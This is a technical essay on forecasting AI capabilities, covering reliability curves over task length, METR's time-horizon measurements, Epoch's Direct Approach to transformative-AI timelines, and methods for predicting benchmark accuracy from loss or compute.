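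Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, responded with a different explanation that fits about as well. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one, and the hardest subtask may decide the outcome. In his model, a task gets a number of random draws that reflects its length, and its difficulty is the largest of them. The AI model gets a number of draws that reflects its ability, and it succeeds if its largest draw exceeds the task's. Every draw is equally likely to be the largest overall, so the AI model's chance of success is its share of the draws. This share is h/(h + t), where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Chess ratings use the same kind of formula. In this account, success declines with task length even though errors don't accumulate.

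METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, without assuming either mechanism (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). On this curve, the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. Hilton's formula is the same curve with a slope of 0.69.

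Ord has since dropped the assumption that the hazard is constant. His February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the hazard is constant and less than 1 if it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but k hardly changed.

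The table compares the four curves for models with the same 50% horizon (own arithmetic).

| Curve | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Success on a task ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.32 | 1/69 | 0.1% |
| Hardest subtask | 0.25 | 1/99 | 9% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 0.20 | 1/202 | 12% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 0.15 | 1/1,160 | 6% |

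The curves are similar near the 50% horizon, where most of the information is, but differ widely elsewhere. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, the constant hazard gives a success rate about a hundred times lower than the logistic curve does. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before seeing the data. He also reports that the fitted Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the fitted logistic curve's. The data are insufficient to settle which curve is right, so the length of task that current models can complete 99% of the time is unknown.

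### The gap between the 80% and 50% horizons

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, appears to be an exception to the constant hazard. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes (own arithmetic). Taken at face value, these figures mean that the model fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant hazard predicts.

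But both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the ratio only restates the curve's slope. A ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a slope of about 0.4 per doubling, while the average slope of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 0.20 (own arithmetic). Failures on short tasks flatten the curve, and so do successes on very long ones. The ratio can therefore fall when a model solves a few more of the longest tasks, even if its record on short tasks has not changed.

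Other analyses also suggest caution. With a Weibull curve, a ratio of 0.09 would require a k of about 0.48 (own arithmetic). Ord had therefore expected Opus 4.5 to have a low k, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to that for other models. Ord calls himself "pretty puzzled" and suspects noise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight line, and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 is near the end of this flat stretch, where a small change in success rates can move the horizon a long way.

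The ratio for this one model is therefore weak evidence. The average slope and Hamilton's result for every model are better reasons to reject a single constant hazard for the whole set of tasks. But they do not show that the hazard falls during any particular task, because tasks may differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord raised in his original paper. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour for some model and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard within each task is constant, but the 80% horizon for the whole set is 0.22 times the 50% horizon (own arithmetic), close to METR's average.

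There is good evidence that tasks do differ in this way. METR found that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts would have given the same result each time on only about 3% of tasks (own arithmetic). Most of the uncertainty is about which tasks the model can do rather than whether it will make a mistake on a given attempt.

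A forecaster using p^n will get the wrong result by averaging error rates over problems before multiplying. Suppose steps fail 0.1% of the time in half the problems and 1.9% of the time in the other half. The average is 1%, which suggests a success rate of about 0.004% on chains of 1,000 steps. But the model would complete 37% of the easier problems and almost none of the others, or 18% overall (own arithmetic). Calculating the chance of success for each problem separately and averaging only at the end avoids this error.

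### METR's measurements of the longest tasks

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR gives no 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks and the result would be sensitive to faults in a few of them. It expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons.

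The human working times used to measure horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in these times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. METR's data are thus better evidence of how fast horizons have grown than of how long they are.

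METR's definition of a task also excludes the cases where p^n should work best. A long task has to be a connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals new problems. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because they could be split among many workers. In connected work, a mistake can ruin later steps, but it can also show up in time for the model to fix it.

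Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

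Success in everyday work may also be growing more slowly than METR's measurements suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI uses its own models to check forecasts. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that the models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. If he is right, forecasters who measure the reliability of each step on tidy problems will overestimate how long a chain a model can complete in practice, even if they combine the step reliabilities correctly.

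## Epoch's Direct Approach: from loss to text that cannot be told from a human's

The calculations for long chains require the number of steps, or a substitute such as human working time. Two researchers at Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, proposed a forecasting method that needs neither, which Epoch calls the Direct Approach. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much text a model could write before an expert could tell that a human had not written it. They argued that a model that can do this for the length of a scientific paper must be able to do the thinking that goes into one. A scaling law then gives the training compute at which a model would reach that length.

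In 2021, Barnett used a simpler method, extrapolating the perplexity of language models to an estimate of the human level. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, his blog post on the new method, he explains that he had wrongly equated the human level with the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability. In a scaling law, this entropy is the floor E, which a model's loss reaches only with infinite compute. He therefore needed to work out how close to the floor is close enough.

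### How a judge tells two writers apart

Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a human or a model wrote it, starting from even odds. An ideal judge knows how likely each writer is to produce each token. If a human would write "cat" next 2% of the time and the model 1% of the time, then seeing "cat" adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the log-odds that the writer is human. A token that the model is more likely to write lowers the log-odds. The judge adds up these log-likelihood ratios and stops when the total passes a threshold in either direction. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test.

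When the writer is human, the average gain per token is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sources:

D(human ‖ model) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)).

Here p(x) is the human's probability for token x, q(x) is the model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Cross-entropy loss is the entropy of human text plus this divergence. If the floor E equals that entropy, the reducible loss is the divergence per token, and the number of tokens the judge needs is

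tokens needed ≈ evidence threshold / reducible loss.

Reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes ln 10, or about 2.3, nats of evidence. If the reducible loss is 0.01 nats per token, an ideal judge needs about 230 tokens. By my calculation, Barnett and Besiroglu's full formula gives about 190, because it allows for judges who stop at the wrong threshold. Halving the reducible loss doubles the number of tokens needed in both cases.

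This derivation starts from independent samples, but each token in a text depends on the ones before it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore assume that language is stationary (its statistics are the same wherever one starts reading) and ergodic (one sufficiently long text is representative of all texts). The average log-ratio per token then converges to the divergence as the text gets longer. They acknowledge that real languages have neither property and treat the assumption as a useful approximation.

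Another problem is that developers measure loss on human text, while the forecast is about a judge reading text that the model writes. For the model's own text, the evidence per token is the divergence in the other direction, D(model ‖ human). *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) derives the same formula and treats the two divergences as roughly equal once the model is close to human, but they can differ. For example, if a model imitates people perfectly except that one token in a hundred is gibberish, its reducible loss is about 0.01 nats, so the formula gives a test length of 230 tokens. A judge who reads the model's own output is certain at the first piece of gibberish, so the test lasts only about 90 tokens on average (own arithmetic).

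The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a related objection in his *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. The derivation assumes that the judge's certainty is just past the threshold when the test ends. Sempere pointed out that this assumption fails if a model has rare but obvious tells, such as the malformed hands in some AI images. He didn't expect the resulting error to be large.

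### k-performance and the slowdown factor

Human judges don't know the exact probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of samples a given judge needs to reliably distinguish the model from a human expert. In their example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise a chess program. Nearly all games end in fewer moves, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

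The Direct Approach uses a slowdown factor, s, to get from an ideal judge to a human one. A human judge updates in the same direction as an ideal judge, but each token changes the log-odds by only 1/s as much. Assuming that people notice only a fraction 1/s of the evidence gives the same result on average. The k-performance for a human judge is therefore s times that for an ideal judge, so with a factor of 50 the 230 tokens become 11,500. Worse judges make the forecast more optimistic, because a model needs less training to fool them.

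No one had measured the factor, so Epoch AI polled its own staff. Their answers gave a distribution with a median of 53, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. As a shortcut, Barnett suggested inferring the factor from how long a text the 2022 model Chinchilla could write coherently. Someone who thinks Chinchilla could write a coherent tweet but not a coherent short blog post would put the factor between 10 and 50. But this bases the estimate on whether the model's text makes sense rather than on whether a judge can identify the model.

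Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a human or a model had written it. Volunteers would be rewarded for speed and good calibration, and the researchers would then compare them with an ideal judge. Liu objects that nobody can calculate the ideal judge's ratios, because the true probability of a human writing a rare phrase is unknown. Liu proposes instead having people distinguish between two language models, whose probabilities are known.

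Liu also estimated the slowdown factor from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens, which is 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Liu calculated that an ideal judge would get 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, which gives a slowdown factor of 5 to 14. The estimate is crude because the game used several different models and the 0.14 comes from a scaling law for ordinary text rather than chat. If the factor is about 10 rather than 53, a given length of text needs about 50,000 times as much compute (own arithmetic).

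Sempere doubted that a single slowdown factor could describe human judges, because a judge who knew their own factor could correct for it and update faster. He thought it more likely that people sometimes take evidence for one side as evidence for the other.

### From length of text to compute

The scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and used the results to build Chinchilla. It gives the loss as

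L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D now stands for the number of training tokens. If a developer divides a compute budget of C = 6ND operations (FLOP) between parameters and data in the best way, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, that is C^(−0.154). Doubling the length of text that passes the test therefore takes about 90 times the compute, and making it ten times longer takes about 3 million times the compute (own arithmetic). Barnett and Besiroglu call the relationship between compute and k-performance linear, but it is a straight line only because both axes of their graph are logarithmic.

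The published versions of the law differ considerably.

| Source of the parameters | E | A | B | α | β | Compute needed to halve reducible loss (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 91 times |
| Epoch's page for its forecasting model | not given | 306 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 91 times |
| Refit from 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 49 times |

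Epoch's value of 306 for A is probably a misprint for 406. If the model used 306, the reducible loss would be about 12% too low and the compute for a given length of text would be less than half what it should be (own arithmetic), which is a small error by the standards of this forecast.

The refit by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) matters more. *Chinchilla Scaling* reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph and found that the published parameters fit them poorly. Much of the problem came from rounding β to 0.28. The curve-fitting software had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. Barnett was a co-author, so both creators of the Direct Approach helped check its main input.

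The next table lists the compute a model would need to write 5,600 tokens, Epoch's figure for the length of a typical scientific paper, before a human judge reached odds of 10 to 1 that a model wrote the text. The compute values are this report's own calculations.

| Slowdown factor | Original parameters | Refitted parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 9.84 (15th percentile) | 2 × 10^35 FLOP | 5 × 10^32 FLOP |
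| 53.1 (median) | 4 × 10^30 FLOP | 4 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 290 (85th percentile) | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |

At the median slowdown, the refit lowers the requirement about a hundredfold. The slowdown factor has a far larger effect, changing the requirement by a factor of more than 100 million between the first and last rows of either column. Epoch estimated that the largest training run of 2023 used about 10^25 FLOP, which is already more than the lowest figure in the table.

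Even in the median case, the original parameters would have to hold over nearly seven orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla's 6 × 10^23 FLOP or so. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large training runs, and they saw some curvature at high compute in their estimate of the best model size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms their advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data, but the Direct Approach depends on a separate question, how much reducible loss is left. In *Skaling* (2026), an alternative formula extrapolated much better than Hoffmann's at long range when both were fitted to a limited selection of training runs, with an error of 1.6 against 9.8. When both were fitted to the full set of runs, they were almost equally accurate. The accuracy of an extrapolation can therefore depend on both the formula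 and which models the forecaster has data for.

### Forecasting the arrival of transformative AI

Epoch used the method to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It reasoned that an AI able to produce scientific work indistinguishable from a human's would probably be transformative. Epoch polled its staff again, this time on the k-performance such an AI would need, and their answers gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The geometric mean of those two bounds is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four typical papers (own arithmetic).

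Because compute rises so steeply with length, the forecast is wide. With the original scaling law, the distributions for k-performance and slowdown together give an 80% interval from about 10^25 to 10^43 FLOP (own arithmetic). Barnett had criticised Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, based on comparisons with the brain and other biological quantities, for spreading its estimates over more than 20 orders of magnitude. The Direct Approach has fewer inputs, but before any adjustments its forecast is nearly as wide. Barnett's own central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, with 10^40 as a hard upper limit.

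An early version of the forecast gave a probability of about 12% that transformative AI already existed. Epoch later adjusted the distribution to account for the fact that no training run had yet produced it. The model converts compute to dates by projecting how fast spending on training, chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency will grow. In the model, transformative AI arrives in the year when the available compute, adjusted for better algorithms, exceeds the amount required.

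For a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar ran the model with three sets of inputs. Two came from a 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and 89 experts, some of whom worked in fields other than AI.

| Inputs | Median arrival year | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2070 | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults | 2036 | 70% | 76% | 80% |
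| Experts | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 74% |
| Superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 66% |

All three rows use Epoch's compute requirement, so the 29 years between the highest and lowest medians come from different assumptions about current spending, growth in spending and the rate of algorithmic progress, not about language models' loss. Growth in spending made the biggest difference. Epoch expected 34% to 91% a year, and the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%.

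Even the later dates are earlier than the forecasters themselves expected. When the tournament's organisers asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, the superforecasters gave it a 3.75% chance and the experts 16%, while the model gives 53% and 65% with their inputs. The organisers defined transformative AI by a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The forecasters may have doubted that the compute in the model would be enough, or that AI which meets the model's requirement would cause such growth.

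In October 2023, Epoch raised the model's estimates for spending growth and algorithmic progress. The last version gives a median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. Epoch says the results are not its authors' overall view.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, tested the model in May 2024. Changing the k-performance and slowdown inputs in ways the group considered reasonable made the median date several decades later. Putting the refitted scaling law into Epoch's original code made the median date earlier. The group reported that Epoch intended to update its model with the refitted law, but Epoch's page still lists the original exponents.

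Liu reached a very different conclusion with the same formula. Assuming a slowdown factor of 10 and no improvement in algorithms, Liu calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to write a convincing 4,000-word paper would need about 2 billion times GPT-4's compute and cost 200 years of global GDP. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI will almost certainly be something other than a scaled-up GPT. The formula alone evidently can't settle whether scaling is enough, because the answer depends on inputs nobody has measured.

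### Why the result is an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu's central assumption is that a model is competent if its text cannot be told from a human expert's. If the model were worse than the expert, a good enough judge could identify it by its mistakes. But a competent model need not be indistinguishable from a human. For example, a program that plays Go better than any human is easy to tell from a human player. Training a competent model may therefore take much less compute than training a perfect imitator, so they describe their result as an upper bound on the compute required.

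Epoch calls the bound "soft" and thinks it is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as AI keeps relying on models of this kind. To turn the bound into an estimate, Epoch moves every requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP, keeping five-sevenths of the distance on a logarithmic scale. For example, a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30. Epoch does not derive the five-sevenths on its page, and the choice has a large effect on the estimate.

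The slowdown factor weakens the argument for a bound. An ideal judge would catch any shortfall in competence, but the forecast uses a slower one. With a factor of 53, a paper can contain 122 nats of divergence before the judge reaches odds of 10 to 1. If all of that divergence fell on 100 crucial reasoning steps, the model could have only a 30% chance of getting each one right (own arithmetic). An expert would quickly reject such a paper, which means that experts notice bad reasoning much faster than unusual word frequencies, and a single slowdown factor can't represent both speeds. The bound holds only if judges are good at spotting the mistakes that matter.

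### Objections and replies

Barnett called the method very speculative and thought it would most likely turn out useless for forecasting transformative AI. He hoped for something better than the existing models. Readers of his post questioned most of the method's steps.

One reader argued that the floor E is not necessarily related to the entropy of language, because it is only the loss that one kind of model, trained in one way on one dataset, would approach in the limit. Barnett agreed, but replied that E should approach the true entropy if the family of models is flexible enough. He conceded that real models might never reach that entropy, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

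This is a serious weakness, because the forecast depends on very small differences in loss. To pass for a human over 5,600 tokens with a slowdown factor of 53, a model needs a reducible loss of about 0.022 nats. The refitted estimate of E is 0.12 nats above the original and has a standard error of 0.03 nats. If a model's floor were 0.1 nats above the entropy of human text, a judge with that slowdown factor would recognise the model after about 1,200 tokens, however much compute was used to train it (own arithmetic). Liu compared Hoffmann's floor of about 0.54 bits per character with other estimates of the entropy of English, which cluster around 0.8. Most of those estimates are upper limits and come from different texts, so the comparison can't show that the floor is wrong.

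The same reader pointed out that people are probably worse than any GPT at predicting the next token, and asked why a low loss should indicate human-level reasoning. Barnett answered that the method uses people's ability to tell a model's long texts from a human's, which is a different skill from predicting tokens. This reply seems right.

A harder problem is that most of the tokens that count towards the loss have little to do with competence. Suppose a model's reducible loss is 0.02 nats per token, with 0.019 from word choice and 0.001 from reasoning. An ideal judge would recognise the model by its style after about 115 tokens, but would need about 2,300 tokens from the reasoning alone (own arithmetic). The model here is more competent than its k-performance suggests, which is consistent with an upper bound.

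The error can also go the other way. Another reader noted that AI companies have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they can get. More data from other sources could then keep lowering the average loss without improving the model's scientific ability. Barnett's post also acknowledges that forecasters may learn little about a model's abilities from its loss on a task, and may need benchmark results instead.

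Hoffmann's law also describes web text, and several readers doubted that it would hold for scientific papers. Barnett agreed that he would need a scaling law for scientific text but said he had no data for one. The length of a paper may be the wrong measure of the thinking behind it. One reader observed that an equation that describes reality is short, but finding it requires keeping many things in mind. Another noted that most science requires looking at the world. Barnett replied that he wanted to predict when models could reason reliably over long sequences, and he acknowledged that such models might not transform the economy at once.

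Readers also questioned whether a model that imitates existing papers could produce new discoveries. Barnett pointed to GPT-3.5's poetry as a sign that models can go beyond their training text. Sempere wondered whether texts containing new discoveries violate the assumption that language is ergodic. One reader thought this assumption biases the forecast towards earlier dates, because much of what people write depends on events outside the text, and a model has access only to the text.

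Sempere also noted that a formula with five adjustable parameters can fit almost anything, though he had no strong view on whether this one was overfitted. He still found the approach elegant and recommended publication. He thought it gave a conditional forecast of an upper bound and was more useful as an input to other forecasts than on its own.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task rather than for imitating people, so the model can become more capable while its writing becomes easier to tell from a human's. This can make the upper bound much too high, though it doesn't refute it, since Barnett never claimed that transformative models would be trained to copy people. A scaling law for loss on human text also provides no information about how far reinforcement learning will take a model. Barnett seems to have moved in this direction. According to *Summary of Epoch's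 AI timelines podcast*, he now sees more compute and data as key drivers of progress, especially in reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Ege Erdil, who worked with him on the refit, thinks that AI will need a new paradigm beyond scaling current designs.

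## Predicting benchmark accuracy from the probability of the correct answer

The Direct Approach is hard to check because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured properly. A forecast of a benchmark score is easier to check, since researchers can train the larger model and give it the test. Most of these forecasts use two-stage prediction, which first predicts a loss from the size of the training run and then converts that loss into accuracy. Early forecasters used the loss on ordinary text, but many later ones use the loss on only the correct answers to the test questions.

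### From GPT-3 to averages over many tasks

Lukas Finnveden made an early forecast of this kind in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had published benchmark scores for GPT-3 and seven smaller versions of it. Finnveden rescaled each benchmark so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant his estimate of the best possible score, then plotted the scores against the models' loss on ordinary text and fitted S-shaped curves. GPT-3 scored about as well as one would expect from the smaller models' results. He estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3.

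In 2022 Finnveden added PaLM, a much larger Google model, without refitting the curves. Google had not published PaLM's loss, so he inferred it from the model's size and data. PaLM's average score was almost exactly on the trend, partly because errors cancelled out. It did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and worse on question answering. Finnveden put little weight on the average because the choice of benchmarks was arbitrary. He added PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023, though he had GPT-4's scores on only a few of the benchmarks.

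Gadre and colleagues tested the idea under controlled conditions. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and fitted the average error on 17 tasks with the formula

error = ε − k·e^(−γL),

where L is the loss on web text and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. This formula gave the forecast across a factor of 20 in compute mentioned earlier. They found individual tasks much harder to predict than the average.

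### The two formulas

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used a loss much closer to the test itself, the negative log-probability of the correct answers. For ARC Challenge, Meta predicted this loss from training compute, then converted it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The extrapolation covered about four orders of magnitude of compute, and the forecast for the largest Llama 3 model was only slightly too low. This result is impressive but covers a single benchmark.

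Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, extended the method to eight multiple-choice tests. They also wanted it to work for overtrained models, which see far more text than the compute-optimal amount for their size, as most recent models do. Two training runs with the same compute can end with different losses if they divide it differently between parameters and data. The first stage therefore uses Hoffmann's formula, which has a separate term for each:

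L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here L is the loss on the correct answers to one test instead of on ordinary text, and Bhagia and colleagues fit the five constants separately for each test. They measure the loss in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the correct answer's probability divided by the answer's length in bytes. The second formula is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))).

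The constant a is negative because accuracy falls as the loss rises. At very low loss, accuracy is close to b, and at very high loss it is close to b + a, which is usually about the accuracy of random guessing. L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k determines how steep the curve is.

For HellaSwag, a test of choosing which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene, the fitted values are a = −0.73, b = 0.99, k = 12.74 and L₀ = 0.77. At a loss of 0.77, a model assigns a probability of about one in two billion to a correct ending of 40 bytes, yet it answers 62.5% of the questions correctly (own arithmetic), because the correct ending only has to be more probable, for its length, than the three wrong ones.

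The table shows what happens on this curve if the first stage predicts a loss that is 5% too high (own arithmetic).

| True loss | True accuracy | Forecast accuracy | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 29.7% | 28.0% | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 53.7% | 8.8 |
| 0.60 | 91.5% | 88.5% | 3.0 |
| 0.50 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 0.8 |

In the middle of the curve, an error of 0.01 bits per byte changes the forecast by 2.3 points. Forecasters are often most interested in this part of the curve because a model goes from mostly failing a test to mostly passing it there. How much the error grows also depends on the test. The curve for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, is about a fifth as steep at its midpoint (own arithmetic).

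### A ladder of small models

Bhagia and colleagues forecast the benchmark accuracy of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. To fit the formulas, they trained 16 "ladder" models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the same data mixture. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two target models. The targets took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model (own arithmetic).

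| Test | 7B forecast | 7B result | 7B error in points | 13B error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 81.2% | 82.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 58.7% | 59.9% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2% | 49.4% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

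The forecasts for the first four tests were accurate to within about two points, while those for the other four were wrong by an average of 6.9 points. On ARC Challenge, the first stage predicted too high a loss for the 7B model, and the second would have given too low an accuracy even with the true loss, so the errors added up. On Social IQa, a test of social situations, the first stage also predicted too high a loss, but the second gave too high an accuracy for that loss, so the errors largely cancelled. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss was 11.7% too low, but accuracy changes slowly with loss on that test, so the accuracy forecast was off by only three points.

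The two formulas together also imply a ceiling on accuracy, because the loss can never fall below E. On ARC-Easy, the fitted constants imply a ceiling of about 79% for models of any size trained this way (own arithmetic). The 7B model scored 84.6% and the 13B model 87.2%, so the fit to the ladder models underestimated how far accuracy could rise. On MMLU the ceiling is about 77%. Neither target model came near it, so the good MMLU forecasts provide little evidence about forecasts for much larger models.

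Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to tell in advance which forecasts would fail. They measured how much the loss fluctuated over the last ten saved versions of a ladder model and compared this with the second-stage error for the 7B model. Across ten tests, the correlation was 0.82. The ten include Winogrande and BoolQ, which they had left out of the main forecasts because the ladder models did not improve steadily on them. Without Winogrande, which had by far the largest error, the correlation falls to about 0.33 (own arithmetic), so noise in small models is a weaker warning sign than the published figure suggests.

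Bhagia and colleagues also tried using the loss on ordinary web text instead of the loss on correct answers. The average relative error fell from 5.9% to 3.0% for the 7B model and from 6.1% to 5.4% for the 13B model (own arithmetic). They still preferred the loss on correct answers because it forecast MMLU better, and MMLU was the test they cared about most. Their results do not show that the probability of the correct answer is generally the better predictor. Including the probabilities of the wrong options made the forecasts worse on average, even though accuracy depends on those probabilities, as the next section explains.

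All these forecasts were for a format in which the evaluator scores the text of each answer. When the models had to choose a lettered option instead, every ladder model scored at chance, so Bhagia and colleagues could not use the ladder to fit the second stage. They instead used early versions of the target models, taken from up to about halfway through training for the 7B model and a quarter of the way for the 13B. This gave errors of only 0.3 and 0.4 points on MMLU, but required completing a large part of the targets' training first. Each target also needed its own curve, because the two models had different accuracies at the same loss.

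### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate loss does more harm than good. They fit accuracy directly to compute with a formula that has only two constants:

−ln Q = A/C^α.

Here C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. Suppose a model scores 30% and a model with ten times the compute scores 50%. The formula then gives 67% and 79% after the next two tenfold increases, and 12% and 3% for models with a tenth and a hundredth of the first model's compute (own arithmetic). The formula therefore produces an S-shaped accuracy curve without a separate sigmoid. At high accuracy, the error rate falls as a power of compute.

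Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks, including school maths and programming. They fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on the maths problems in GSM8K. A more flexible formula that allows the trend to bend once had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points.

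Krajewski and colleagues then compared the direct formula with two-stage prediction on the same models. The average error was 1.5 points for the direct formula, 4.7 for two stages with a sigmoid, and 4.4 for two stages with a straight line instead. They attribute the larger two-stage errors to compounding, in which the second stage enlarges the errors of the first, as in the HellaSwag example.

The comparison apparently covers only five multiple-choice tests (ARC-Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag) and leaves out maths and programming, because its averages exactly match those for the five tests (own arithmetic). Krajewski and colleagues write that the two-stage models often fit the training data better even though they predict worse. In their averages, however, the direct formula fits better, explaining 98.6% of the variation in the training data compared with 97.4% for the two-stage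 sigmoid. The two-stage formulas may simply have been a poor fit for these models.

Krajewski and colleagues fit the direct formula only to models that score at least five points above chance, because lower scores are too noisy. They add that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test. This seriously limits the formula's use for forecasting new abilities. If every existing model is still guessing, there is no data to fit, even though the probability of the correct answer may already be rising. Changing the training data can also remove the trend. The models they trained only on web text performed at chance on maths and programming.

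### What counts as predictable

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues tested their models, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, as loss fell, accuracy got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

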